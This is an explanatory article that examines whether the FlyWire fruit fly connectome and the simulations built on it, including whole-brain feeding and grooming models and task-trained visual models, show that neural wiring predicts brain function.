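# Fruit fly connectome simulations as evidence that wiring predicts brain function

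## What does a wiring diagram of a fly brain record, and what does it leave out?

A connectome simulation is a computer model of a nervous system that takes its structure from a map of a real animal's wiring. Most recent ones model the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the most complex animal whose whole brain biologists have mapped synapse by synapse. The FlyWire consortium published that map in October 2024. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) reports 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses in the brain of one seven-day-old female. Researchers have since used the map to study how much of what a brain does follows from which neurons connect to which.

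A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its inputs raise or lower the voltage across its membrane, and in most neurons, a voltage that crosses a threshold triggers a spike, a brief pulse that travels along the cell's branches. Neurons pass signals on at synapses, where the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter that acts on receptor molecules in the receiving cell. Excitatory synapses make the receiving cell more likely to spike, while inhibitory synapses make it less likely.

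A connectome maps these connections by giving, for every pair of neurons, the number of synapses from the first to the second. The map becomes a signed matrix if the counts are made positive where the sender excites the receiver and negative where it inhibits it. Here is one for three imaginary neurons, with senders in the rows and receivers in the columns.

| | onto A | onto B | onto C |
|---|---|---|---|
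| from A (excitatory) | 0 | +20 | +8 |
| from B (inhibitory) | 0 | 0 | −15 |
| from C (excitatory) | +6 | 0 | 0 |

When A fires, C receives 8 units of excitation. But A also drives B, and if B fires, C receives 15 units of inhibition, for a net input of −7. So whether A switches C on or off depends on whether 20 synapses are enough to make B fire, which the table does not show. FlyWire's matrix has the same form, with 139,255 rows and columns. Nearly all of its 19 billion entries are zero, and 2.7 million are nonzero if only pairs with five or more synapses count as connected.

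### From a brain in resin to a matrix

The wiring diagram is based on older images, which Zheng, Lauritzen and colleagues (2018) described in *A Complete Electron Microscopy Volume of the Brain of Adult Drosophila melanogaster*. They soaked a fly brain in heavy metals, which make cell membranes stand out under an electron beam, and set it in resin. They then cut the block with a diamond knife into 7,062 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed all but 12 of them at 4 nanometres per pixel, producing about 21 million images. This much work was necessary because light microscopes cannot resolve every fine branch and synapse in a block of tissue.

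Dorkenwald and colleagues then realigned the slices into a single volume. A neural network found the boundaries between cells, and software joined the regions inside those boundaries into three-dimensional pieces of neuron. Automatic segmentation sometimes fuses parts of different cells or breaks one cell into fragments, so people had to correct both kinds of mistake. Fly laboratories, professional teams at Princeton and Cambridge, and players of Eyewire, an online neuron-tracing game, made just over 3 million edits. The edits took an average of 79 seconds each, or about 33 years of full-time work in total. When expert proofreaders rechecked 826 randomly chosen neurons, the earlier version scored 99.2% for accuracy by volume.

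That figure somewhat overstates how complete the wiring is, because most of a neuron's volume is in its thick branches, where the proofreaders concentrated their work. Most of the receiving ends of synapses are on thin twigs. Dorkenwald and colleagues could assign 93.7% of the sending ends to a proofread neuron, but only 44.7% of the receiving ends. The remaining receiving ends belong to stray fragments, and raising their assigned share to 50% would mean checking more than 700,000 fragments. The synapse counts in the matrix are therefore well below the true counts. A model that multiplies every count by the same factor can correct for a uniform shortfall, but this shortfall varies from region to region.

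A program detected the synapses in a separate step, without human correction. *Automatic Detection of Synaptic Partners in a Whole-Brain Drosophila EM Dataset* (Buhmann, Sheridan and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained on 1,965 hand-marked synapses, all from one part of the mushroom body, a structure that flies need for learning about smells. The network found 244 million possible synapses across the brain, which Dorkenwald and colleagues cut to about 130 million by removing doubtful and duplicate ones. Buhmann's team measured accuracy with the F-score, the harmonic mean of the share of detections that are real and the share of real synapses that the program finds. The score was 0.75 in the region that supplied the training data and 0.60 in the worst of the three other regions tested. Human annotators who marked the same small cubes of image data agreed with one another at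 only 0.73 to 0.83, so part of the error comes from the images themselves.

The program is rather unreliable at detecting single synapses but much more reliable at detecting connections of several synapses, because independent errors seldom affect the same pair of cells. When Buhmann and colleagues tested whether it could tell if two neurons shared at least five synapses, it was right in 92% to 96% of cases. For this reason, FlyWire's own analyses use the same cut-off of five synapses.

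Synapse detection was less accurate for sensory neurons, which is a problem for simulation because modellers feed the stimulus in through them. A later preprint, *New Synapse Detection in the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, reports new detection networks with F-scores up to 0.23 higher in the difficult areas, which include the photoreceptors and the neurons that sense movement of the antennae. FlyWire now offers the newly detected synapses alongside the old ones.

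The plus and minus signs come from the last step. Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, trained a neural network to identify which transmitter a fly synapse releases from electron micrographs, which human experts cannot do reliably. The training data were small cubes of image around synapses from neurons whose transmitter was already known from other methods. The network chose correctly among six transmitters for 87% of single synapses, and for 94% of neurons when the most common prediction across each neuron's synapses was used. FlyWire then treats acetylcholine as excitatory and GABA and glutamate as inhibitory.

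If the 94% accuracy held across the brain, some 8,000 neurons would be assigned the wrong transmitter. Many of those errors would not harm a simulation, since confusing GABA with glutamate doesn't change a connection's sign. Others would reverse the sign of a neuron's entire row in the matrix, because the method assumes that each neuron releases one transmitter at all its synapses, which is not always true. The method was weakest on serotonin, for which Eckstein and colleagues classified only 33% of the known cell types correctly. The network also misclassified Kenyon cells, the principal neurons of the mushroom body, as dopamine neurons, although they release acetylcholine.

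All this describes one fly, but it can guide work on others because fly neurons come in types that recur from animal to animal. An experimenter can therefore find the counterpart of a mapped cell in a living fly and record from it. The preprint *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. It found that strong connections mostly recurred, but the number of synapses in a connection varied surprisingly, even between the left and right sides of the same brain. Neuron counts also differ between releases of the same map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* used an earlier FlyWire release, which had 127,978 neurons and still lacked many photoreceptors.

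### What the map leaves out

Even a flawless version of this matrix would count synapses without giving the size of the voltage change that one synapse produces. A modeller has to supply that number, and usually assumes that a connection's strength is proportional to its synapse count. Other things being equal, a connection with more synapses should be stronger. But Dorkenwald and colleagues also cite evidence that an inhibitory synapse in the fly can have ten times the conductance (the ease with which current passes through) of an excitatory one. With that difference included, neuron B's −15 in the example would become something like −150. In some fly neurons, inhibition short-circuits excitation rather than subtracting from it, so adding up a column of the matrix gives the wrong answer. The sign of a connection is also partly a guess, since it depends on the receptors of the receiving cell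 as well as on the transmitter, as *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* notes.

Each neuron also has electrical properties, including its resting voltage, how quickly it leaks charge, and its firing threshold. These depend largely on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that the images do not identify. Two cells with the same inputs on the map may respond quite differently, one with a single spike and the other with a long burst. A modeler with only the map must either give every neuron the same values or get them from another source. Parts of a very large neuron can also work more or less independently. The best-connected neuron in the brain, a visual cell named CT1, sends signals to 6,399 others, and Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that such a cell might be better treated as many units.

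Some neurons connect through gap junctions, channels that let current pass between cells without a neurotransmitter. FlyWire's images are too coarse to show them. A zero in the matrix therefore means that the map has no chemical synapse between two cells, which may still be tightly coupled through gap junctions.

Neuromodulation is even harder to recover from images. Besides the fast transmitters, flies use dopamine, serotonin and octopamine, to which the plus-or-minus rule assigns no sign. They also use about 53 neuropeptides and peptide hormones, according to Eckstein and colleagues. These chemicals can change how a neuron responds to its other inputs, often at a distance from the cell that released them, so a list of synapses does not show which neurons they reach.

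Modulators play a large part in setting an animal's internal state. A hungry fly and a sated one could have almost the same wiring and still react differently to a drop of sugar. The matrix comes from a dead brain and does not record what the neurons were doing or which chemicals surrounded them.

Finally, the map leaves out the body. FlyWire stops at the neck, where it cuts through 1,303 neurons that run down from the brain and 2,362 that run up to it. The motor neurons for the legs and wings lie beyond the cut, in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. FlyWire does include 106 motor neurons that serve the head, so a simulation can follow a taste signal to a neuron that moves the mouthparts. A simulation of walking can only go as far as a command leaving the brain. The matrix also doesn't capture how a real fly's movement changes what it senses.

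### Maps that reach past the neck

Two maps from 2026 fill the gap at the neck by including both the brain and the nerve cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in *Nature*, describes one of them, BANC (Brain And Nerve Cord), which contains about 156,000 neurons from one adult female. BANC links motor neurons to the muscles of the legs, wings, neck and mouthparts, and sensory neurons to the organs that send them signals. It also matches many hormone-releasing cells to the peptides they release and the organs they act on, which partly fills one of FlyWire's omissions. However, BANC is a less complete reconstruction than FlyWire. Only 23% of the receiving ends of its synapses could be assigned to an identified cell, roughly half FlyWire's rate.

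The other map is of a male fly, and Google Research made it with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026, with a paper in *Cell*, as the largest brain map to date. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* puts it at 166,000 neurons. The main advance is that biologists can now compare a male and a female brain synapse by synapse, as MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) explains. FlyWire still has an advantage for vision over both newer maps, which lack the lamina, the first relay station behind the eye. Even a map that runs to the muscles doesn't record how hard a muscle pulls or how a leg swings, so a modeller has to build the body separately.

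### Two claims about wiring

People draw two conclusions from simulations built on these maps. The more modest one is that wiring, together with a few simple rules for how neurons respond to input, predicts what particular neurons do. Experimenters can test this claim circuit by circuit, as Philip Shiu and colleagues did for feeding and grooming and Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did for motion vision. It may hold for some circuits and not others, and modellers can use outside knowledge as long as they say how much they used.

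The bolder conclusion concerns whole brain emulation, and the case for it predates FlyWire by 16 years. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked what it would take to scan a particular brain and build software that behaves in essentially the same way. They distinguish a simulation, which has some of the original's properties, from an emulation, a one-to-one model that has all the relevant ones and reproduces the internal chain of causes as well as the outward behaviour.

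The roadmap's central hypothesis is that the builders would need a database of low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of how those parts produce intelligence. For example, rhythmic activity across the brain might help to bind concepts together. If the rhythm arises from the properties of neurons and their networks, a correct simulation of those properties will produce it, even if nobody knows what it is for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, later described this approach as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it". The 2026 claim to have "uploaded" a fly belongs to this line of thought.

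Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding", because builders must know which data matter and how to test the result. The crucial assumption they state is scale separation, which holds that at some level of detail between the atom and the whole brain, finer details stop affecting what happens at larger scales, so a simplified part can stand in for the real one. They concluded that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

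In 2008, most participants in the workshop behind the roadmap thought the level lay somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and models that track the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Fly simulations with simple spiking neurons are at the coarse end of that range. Even the next level down requires data on each neuron's ion channels and state of modulation, neither of which FlyWire records.

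## How well did a model built from wiring alone predict feeding and grooming?

The best-known test of the modest claim is *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), published in the same month as the FlyWire map. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues simulated all 127,400 neurons in an early release of the map and gave every one the same electrical properties. They switched on chosen sensory neurons in the simulation and checked whether activity reached the neurons that drive feeding and grooming in living flies.

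### One set of equations for every neuron

Each model neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest kinds of model neuron that spikes. It has a voltage v, which rests at −52 mV, and a quantity g, which sums recent input from other neurons. They change as follows:

dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

g becomes g + w whenever an upstream neuron spikes

Each neuron's voltage drifts towards a level that is g millivolts above rest, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. g decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, so without new input the voltage returns to rest. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron spikes, resets to rest and doesn't respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike adds w to the g of each downstream neuron. The weight w is the connection's synapse count times 0.275 millivolts, with a minus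 sign if the sending neuron is inhibitory.

These constants determine how much input makes a neuron fire. If N synapses onto a resting neuron act at the same instant, g jumps by 0.275 × N mV. But g decays four times faster than the voltage responds, so the voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later at only 15.7% of that jump. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so reaching it takes a jump in g of 44.5 mV, or 162 synapses.

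Steady input needs far fewer synapses to make a model neuron fire. If N synapses each act 100 times a second, g averages 0.275 × N × 100 × 0.005, or 0.1375 × N mV, which reaches 7 mV at 51 synapses. Randomly timed input can need even fewer, because spikes sometimes bunch together. By contrast, one spike through a five-synapse connection moves its target by about 0.2 mV. A model neuron therefore fires only when many inputs converge on it or when a strong input keeps firing.

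### What went in besides the wiring

Shiu and colleagues took all the constants from earlier fly recordings and models except the 0.275 mV, the model's only free parameter. They chose this value so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 Hz (100 spikes a second) would make a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) calls this approach the most minimalist version of connectome simulation.

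The model has only one fitted number, which is very few for a network of this size, but it also uses other outside knowledge. The matrix doesn't show which neurons taste sugar. Anatomists had already identified them by shape, and Shiu and colleagues confirmed the labels by grouping the taste neurons according to their connections. They then used the measured responses of downstream neurons in starved flies to decide which group was sugar and which was water. They also had to know that MN9 was the output to read.

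Shiu and colleagues also chose which neurons to treat as excitatory and which as inhibitory. They followed FlyWire in treating glutamate as inhibitory, although it can also excite fly neurons. They treated neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine as excitatory, which is a rough approximation of neuromodulation. Model neurons fire only when the experimenter or input from other neurons drives them.

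### Feeding

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the folding mouthpart it feeds through. The motor neuron MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, so an experimenter can tell whether MN9 is active by watching the fly. In the simulation, sugar input made MN9 fire, but this isn't an independent prediction because the researchers chose the free parameter to produce it.

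In a more informative control, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random. Sugar input at 100 Hz then activated MN9 in 1 of 100 runs, compared with every run on the real connectome. So whether the signal reaches MN9 depends on which connections are strong, not just on the overall mix of strong and weak ones. The comparison somewhat favours the real wiring, because they had tuned the constant on it.

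Sugar input activated only a small part of the network, from 45 neurons at 10 Hz to 455 at 200 Hz. Earlier experiments had found ten cell types that respond to sugar and can each trigger proboscis extension. All ten responded in the simulation, which would be very unlikely by chance when so few neurons respond. The model was less accurate about what these cells do. Eight of the ten types made MN9 fire when activated. Five of the ten are necessary for a fly to extend its proboscis in response to sugar, and silencing three of those five in the simulation cut MN9's firing by more than 20%. Silencing a fourth caused a smaller but statistically significant drop.

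The model made a more surprising prediction about taste neurons that carry a receptor called Ir94e. These neurons respond to low salt, among other things, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to it, but in the simulation they suppressed MN9. When Shiu and colleagues activated these neurons optogenetically in living flies, the flies extended their proboscises less often to a weak sugar solution. The model also correctly predicted that strong bitter input would abolish the response to strong sugar, while Ir94e input would not.

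Shiu and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on water. In the model, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 in common, when each taste was strong enough to make MN9 fire at 40 Hz. The researchers recorded from two cell types that the model predicted would respond to water, Fudog and Zorro, and both did. They also silenced 11 cell types in thirsty flies. The model was right about five of the six it predicted were necessary for drinking and four of the five it predicted were unnecessary. The overlap between the sugar and water responses also suggested that sugar neurons might help a fly respond to water, and silencing them made flies extend their proboscises to water less often.

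### Grooming

Grooming is a useful second case because its neurons barely overlap with the feeding circuit Shiu and colleagues used to tune the model. When something disturbs a fly's antennae, touch and vibration sensors in Johnston's organ trigger antennal grooming. Earlier work had traced the signal through two types of interneuron, aBN1 and aBN2, to the neurons aDN1 and aDN2, which carry the command towards the legs.

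Shiu and colleagues found this pathway in the simulation by starting with only the sensory neurons and the command neurons. When they activated 147 sensory neurons, all four cell types responded. They then activated the 300 most responsive neurons one at a time. Apart from aDN1 itself, only aBN1, aDN2 and two other neurons could make aDN1 fire, and the last two drove it at less than 2 Hz. Silencing neurons one at a time also identified aBN1 and aDN2, along with one cell of the aBN2 class.

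In Shiu and colleagues' most telling grooming result, the simulation predicted that the sensory neurons called JO-CE would strongly drive aBN1 but that another group, JO-F, would not. Imaging in living flies confirmed this. The direct connections alone would have suggested that both groups drive aBN1, since JO-CE connects to it with 103 synapses and JO-F with 78. By the arithmetic above, 78 synapses acting at 100 Hz would hold aBN1 about 10.7 mV above rest if nothing opposed them, well over the threshold. One explanation, based on the model, is that JO-F neurons also excite three probably inhibitory cells that connect to aBN1. Silencing those three cells in the simulation let JO-F drive aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not tested this in flies.

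### How accurate is 91%?

In their largest test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 cell types from the fly's main feeding region, one type at a time, and watched whether the rostrum moved. They compared the results with simulations that drove the same cells at 50 Hz.

| | Rostrum moved | Rostrum did not move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted MN9 would fire | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted MN9 would stay silent | 4 | 91 |

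The model correctly predicted whether 101 of 106 neuron types (95%) move the rostrum. Only 14 types do, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. The gap between those scores understates the model's usefulness, because always answering "no" would never find an activator. The model named 11 candidates and 10 were real activators, whereas 11 types picked at random would include one or two on average. Such a list would save a laboratory a great deal of work in choosing which neurons to test, though it would miss more than a quarter of the activators. The result also depends on the simulated firing rate, since driving the cells at 200 Hz added five false positives.

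Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 neuron types, the figure is 84%, or about 49 of the remaining 58 predictions. The lower figure is a better summary, although the 58 predictions cover several kinds of question, and the success rate expected from guessing is not the same for all of them.

Accuracy stayed fairly high when Shiu and colleagues changed the model's parameters. It was 85% when they lowered the free parameter by 30% and 88% when they raised it by 30%, adjusting sensory input to compensate. Changing the strength of inhibition relative to excitation by 50% in either direction gave 88% and 89%. These changes are small compared with the tenfold difference in conductance that Dorkenwald and colleagues mention. Whether glutamate was inhibitory or excitatory mattered more. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory,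 bitter and Ir94e neurons no longer suppressed feeding, and the screen's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 16%. The Ir94e prediction therefore depends on an assumption about glutamate as well as on the wiring.

### Stopping a walking fly

Sapkal, Mancini and colleagues (2024), in *Neural circuit mechanisms underlying context-specific halting in Drosophila*, used the same model to study how flies stop walking. They had found three cell types that halt a fly when activated, which they named Foxglove, Bluebell and Brake. In living flies, they activated each type together with neurons that trigger walking, then simulated the same pairs to see where the halting and walking signals converged.

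P9, one of the walking neurons, makes a fly walk forward and turn. In the simulation, Bluebell suppressed most of the descending neurons that P9 activates to carry commands to the nerve cord, while Foxglove suppressed only one, oDN1. This fits the flies' behaviour, which was mostly to stop when Bluebell was active but to keep pivoting on the spot when Foxglove was. The simulation also identified BDN2, a descending neuron that Foxglove inhibits strongly and Bluebell does not.

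Sapkal and colleagues then made fly lines to control oDN1 and BDN2. Activating either neuron started the flies walking, but only silencing BDN2 slowed them. The model also predicted that sugar would activate Foxglove strongly and Bluebell weakly, and recordings from starved flies matched the prediction. Flies with Foxglove silenced did not stay on a sugary surface.

The review *Connectomes* presents this work as an example of experiments confirming hypotheses drawn from the wiring. That is fair for oDN1 and BDN2, but the simulations of paired activations were run to reproduce responses already known in flies.

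The model only partly predicted the effect of the Brake neurons. When they were activated together with BPN, a neuron that drives walking, they suppressed only some of the descending neurons in the simulation, whereas real flies stopped completely. Brake neurons also stiffen the leg joints by acting in the nerve cord, which FlyWire doesn't include. Sapkal and colleagues confirmed this in headless flies, which walk backward when a particular neuron is active but stayed still when Brake was active too.

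### Why the model fails where it does

The activators that the screen missed include Phantom and Tentacular, which the model treats as inhibitory, and Usnea, which may work through neuropeptides.

Activating Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis, even though Phantom inhibits other neurons. Shiu and colleagues suggest that it inhibits Scapula, which in turn inhibits Roundup, a neuron that drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active, activating Phantom would free Roundup from that inhibition. In the model, Scapula is silent to begin with, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model will have the same problem with any circuit that works by suppressing an inhibitory neuron.

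The original model's lack of background activity hides some effects of inhibition, but adding that activity can obscure weak signals. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the same equations and constants to BANC, the map of another female's brain and nerve cord. When they gave every neuron random input at 2 Hz, MN9's response to sugar fell from 1.9 Hz to 0.35 Hz, too weak to pass their test.

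The same background made other effects visible. A steering neuron called DNa02 now reduced the drive to the leg motor neurons on its own side, as it appears to do in real flies, though the effect fell just short of the threshold that Minnick and colleagues had set in advance. A more realistic background would have to come from the network itself. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) cites an August 2026 preprint by Li and colleagues that fits a connectome model to brain-wide recordings to find which neurons and synapses sustain spontaneous activity. Such a model may be more lifelike, but because it is fitted to recordings, it can't show what wiring alone predicts.

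The model's prediction for Usnea fails for a different reason. Silencing this neuron makes flies less likely to extend their proboscises, but the model predicted no such effect. Shiu and colleagues suspected a neuropeptide, so they reduced the activity, in Usnea alone, of a gene needed to process neuropeptides. This had the same effect as silencing the neuron, which suggests that Usnea acts through a neuropeptide signal that synapse counts do not capture. They expect the model to do poorly wherever neuromodulation is extensive, and they cite similar evidence from worms.

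The effect of leaving out gap junctions is clearest in the escape circuit. A large neuron called the giant fiber triggers take-off through a motor neuron, but Minnick and colleagues found only 13 chemical synapses between them across both sides of the body. In the model, the motor neuron did not respond. In living flies, gap junctions couple the two cells. When they added a connection worth 104 synapses on each side by hand, the motor neuron responded, and at 208 it fired once for every giant fiber spike.

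In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) found a related problem with smell. The released wiring produced almost the same response to different odours. The sets of relay neurons that any two odours activated had an average overlap of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Asis traced the fault to 44 excitatory neurons in the brain's first smell centre, where real flies also use gap junctions. Reversing the sign of those neurons' output cut the overlap to 0.06 but left too few cells active in the mushroom body, so Asis also made the connections into the mushroom body eight times stronger. Such changes can be reasonable, but each one makes the model less a test of wiring alone.

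### Reruns, a second fly and learning

Other groups have rerun parts of the model. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) moved it to 12 brain-inspired computer chips and compared the results of the sugar experiment with those from the original software (*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*). The activity was similar, and the chips ran much faster. Because the comparison used no new data from flies, it checks only the computation.

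Asis tested 13 of the original results in a version of the model that dropped every connection with fewer than five synapses and included the altered odour neurons. This version fully reproduced eight results, partly reproduced three and failed to reproduce two. One of the failures probably occurred because dropping weak connections reduced the response to faint sugar. Asis tested only five of the results with the released settings, and the model reproduced four. The fifth failed only because one motor neuron's firing dipped slightly.

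Minnick and colleagues' work on BANC is a harder test, because Shiu and colleagues had tuned the 0.275 mV value on a different fly. Sugar input still activated MN9, and bitter and Ir94e input still suppressed it. MN9 stayed silent in a control that kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections but changed its partners. The route from sugar to MN9 therefore recurs in a second animal, but the response was weaker. MN9 fired at only 1.9 Hz with sugar input at 200 Hz, and not at all at 100 Hz. Water input did not activate MN9, although it had in the original model. BANC's less complete reconstruction may explain part of the shortfall.

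Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways against criteria they had written beforehand, and seven passed. One of the seven extends the grooming results past the neck. In that test, DNg12, a command neuron type for grooming, drove the front-leg motor neurons at 24.6 Hz and left those of the middle and hind legs almost silent.

Some modellers now also adjust the free parameter. *Connectomic analysis of taste circuits in Drosophila* kept the default value, but Christie and colleagues, in *From perception to valence*, varied it to control how far a taste signal spread. With 0.39 mV per synapse, they found that sugar reached about 200 of the 307 dopamine neurons in a group that signals reward. Asis repeated the protocol with values from 0.37 to 0.39 mV and never saw more than 17 respond. The discrepancy may come from a setting that Asis could not match. Until someone finds the cause, the predicted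 link from sugar to reward is uncertain.

Asis also added learning to the model, which the original cannot do because its synapses never change. In Asis's version, dopamine weakens the connections from active mushroom-body cells to the output neurons that promote approach. Asis activated dopamine neurons that signal punishment while presenting one odour. After 30 pairings, the approach neurons' response to that odour had fallen from 11.3 Hz to 0.3 Hz, while their response to a second odour had changed little. When the learning rule used the activity of randomly chosen cells instead of the correct ones, the effect almost disappeared.

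The wiring kept the two odours separate after Asis made the repairs, but the learning rule and the punishment signal came from outside the map. The result also depended on the weakest connections, those with fewer than five synapses. When Asis restored them, the learned change more than doubled and appeared in the output neurons that promote avoidance as well.

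## Can wiring and a known task predict how visual neurons respond?

A taste signal only has to reach the right motor neuron, but a neuron that detects motion must respond to an edge moving one way and ignore the same edge moving the other way. That depends on timing, which a connectome doesn't record. Shiu and colleagues fitted one number for the whole brain. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the fly's motion circuits with 734 numbers to fit. The researchers set these by task optimization, training the model to estimate motion in video without using any recordings of neural activity. They then checked whether its neurons behaved like real ones.

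### A repeating model of the optic lobe

A fruit fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets. Each facet has a column of neurons behind it in the optic lobe, the visual part of the brain, and many cell types appear once in every column. This regularity allowed Lappalainen and colleagues to build a large model from small samples. The model's wiring came from earlier reconstructions at the Janelia Research Campus, not from FlyWire. They worked out which column each neuron belonged to, averaged the synapse counts between cell types, and repeated the pattern across 721 columns. The finished model has 64 cell types, 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections.

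Some of the wiring needed repair by hand. Neither of the two main reconstructions included the connections of the lamina, so Lappalainen and colleagues refined a hand-built version from earlier work. The reconstruction had also partly missed a sideways offset in the connections from Tm9 cells to the motion detector T5, so they replaced those connections with a pattern based on published anatomy. The offset matters because a cell can't detect the direction of motion unless its inputs come from different points in space. They took the signs of the connections mostly from data on which genes each cell type expresses, and guessed them for a few types that had no data.

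Many neurons in this part of the brain don't spike. They release more transmitter as their voltage rises, and the model represents them like this:

τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest + light + the sum of inputs from other neurons

input from neuron j = α × sign × synapse count × max(V_j, 0)

Only photoreceptors receive the light term. Each cell type has its own resting voltage, V_rest, and its own time constant, τ, which sets how quickly it responds. The strength of a single synapse, α, is the same for all connections between a given pair of types. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell onto a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five, but a synapse from a Tm3 cell onto T4 can be stronger or weaker than one from Mi1. The very large neuron CT1 counts as two types, so there are 65 resting voltages and 65 time constants. With the 604 synapse strengths, the model has 734 free parameters.

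Lappalainen and colleagues also calculated how many numbers they would have had to fit with fewer constraints.

| Constraints, added one at a time | Numbers to fit |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2.2 billion |
| The wiring repeats from column to column | 3.0 million |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 385,000 |
| Only the 604 pairs of types found in the map connect | about 55,000 |
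| Relative strengths follow synapse counts | 734 |

Assuming that the optic lobe has a repeating structure reduces the number of unknowns the most. Much of the central brain lacks such a structure, so this method would leave many more unknowns there.

### Training on an animated film

The training clips came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which researchers have the true motion at every pixel. Lappalainen and colleagues converted the clips to greyscale and averaged them over 13-by-13-pixel blocks, one per column, to imitate a fly's coarse view. The model had to estimate optic flow, which is how fast and in what direction each part of the image appears to move.

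A second network, the decoder, translates the activity of 34 cell types into these arrows. It receives their activity at only one instant, because the model neurons would have little to learn if the decoder could detect motion by itself. A single frame doesn't show which way something is moving, so the fly network has to compare past and present. The training algorithm adjusts both networks together, in small steps that reduce the gap between the estimated arrows and the true ones.

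Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models this way. The models performed the task about equally well despite having different parameter values. The researchers compared the ten best models with results from 26 earlier studies of real flies.

### What the trained models got right

Visual neurons differ in whether they respond more strongly to light or to dark. Experimenters had established the preference of 32 cell types in the model. The median prediction across the models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30.

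The models also reproduced the best-known result in fly motion vision. T4 cells detect moving bright edges and T5 cells detect moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that prefer four different directions. The models correctly predicted that both types are direction-selective and that their main input cells are not. Direction selectivity requires lopsided input from several columns, but a simple rule based on that anatomy would have done worse than the models. Nineteen cell types appear to have such input, and the models predicted direction selectivity in only 12 of them, including all eight T4 and T5 subtypes.

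The best group of models makes a clear error about Tm4, an input to T5. It predicts that a flash of light on a single facet will raise Tm4's voltage, but in real flies the voltage falls. The models also leave out gap junctions and neuromodulation, both of which affect this circuit.

In the models, a T4 cell receives fast excitation from its own column and slower inhibition from one side. An edge moving in the preferred direction triggers the excitation first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the other way triggers the inhibition early enough to cancel the excitation. Recordings from flies show the same arrangement. However, Lappalainen and colleagues selected these models because the models' tuning matched known recordings, so this result is not a prediction from wiring and task alone.

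### Predictions for neurons nobody had recorded

A successful new prediction is stronger evidence than agreement with known results, and many new predictions were still possible. The optic lobe has more than 200 cell types of its own, and physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of them, according to *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*.

The most interesting new prediction is that a cell type called TmY3 detects moving bright edges. It receives no input from T4, T5 or any other known motion detector, so it would be part of a separate motion pathway. But the 50 models fell into four groups that disagreed about TmY3. In the group with the lowest task error, it preferred front-to-back or downward motion. In another group it preferred back-to-front motion, and in the remaining two it had no preferred direction. Lappalainen and colleagues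 favour the group with the lowest error because only its models consistently gave TmY3's input cells the correct preference for light or dark. Whether real TmY3 cells detect motion is still unsettled.

A year later, Currier and Clandinin (2025) tested predictions from wiring more broadly in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*. They recorded the visual responses of 91 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the connectome. The predictions were accurate for orientation tuning, a cell's preference for lines at a particular angle, but surprisingly poor for the size of the area to which a cell responds. They also found that a cell's strongest inputs had a disproportionately large influence on its responses. Because the study tested connectomic predictions in general, it doesn't measure the trained models' accuracy, but it suggests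 that success in predicting one visual property may not extend to another.

### What each ingredient contributes

Lappalainen and colleagues tested how much the training mattered by giving 50 models the true wiring but random parameters, and training only the decoder. These models still predicted light and dark preferences accurately, so the 32 correct predictions provide little evidence about the value of task optimization.

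Whether each connection excites or inhibits explains much of this. Photoreceptors become more active in light and inhibit a cell type called L1, so L1's voltage falls. L1 then releases less of the transmitter that inhibits Mi1, so Mi1's voltage rises. Because both connections are inhibitory, Mi1 prefers light whatever their exact strengths. A cell's preference for a direction of motion, however, depends on the relative timing and strength of several inputs, and the models with random parameters predicted it poorly.

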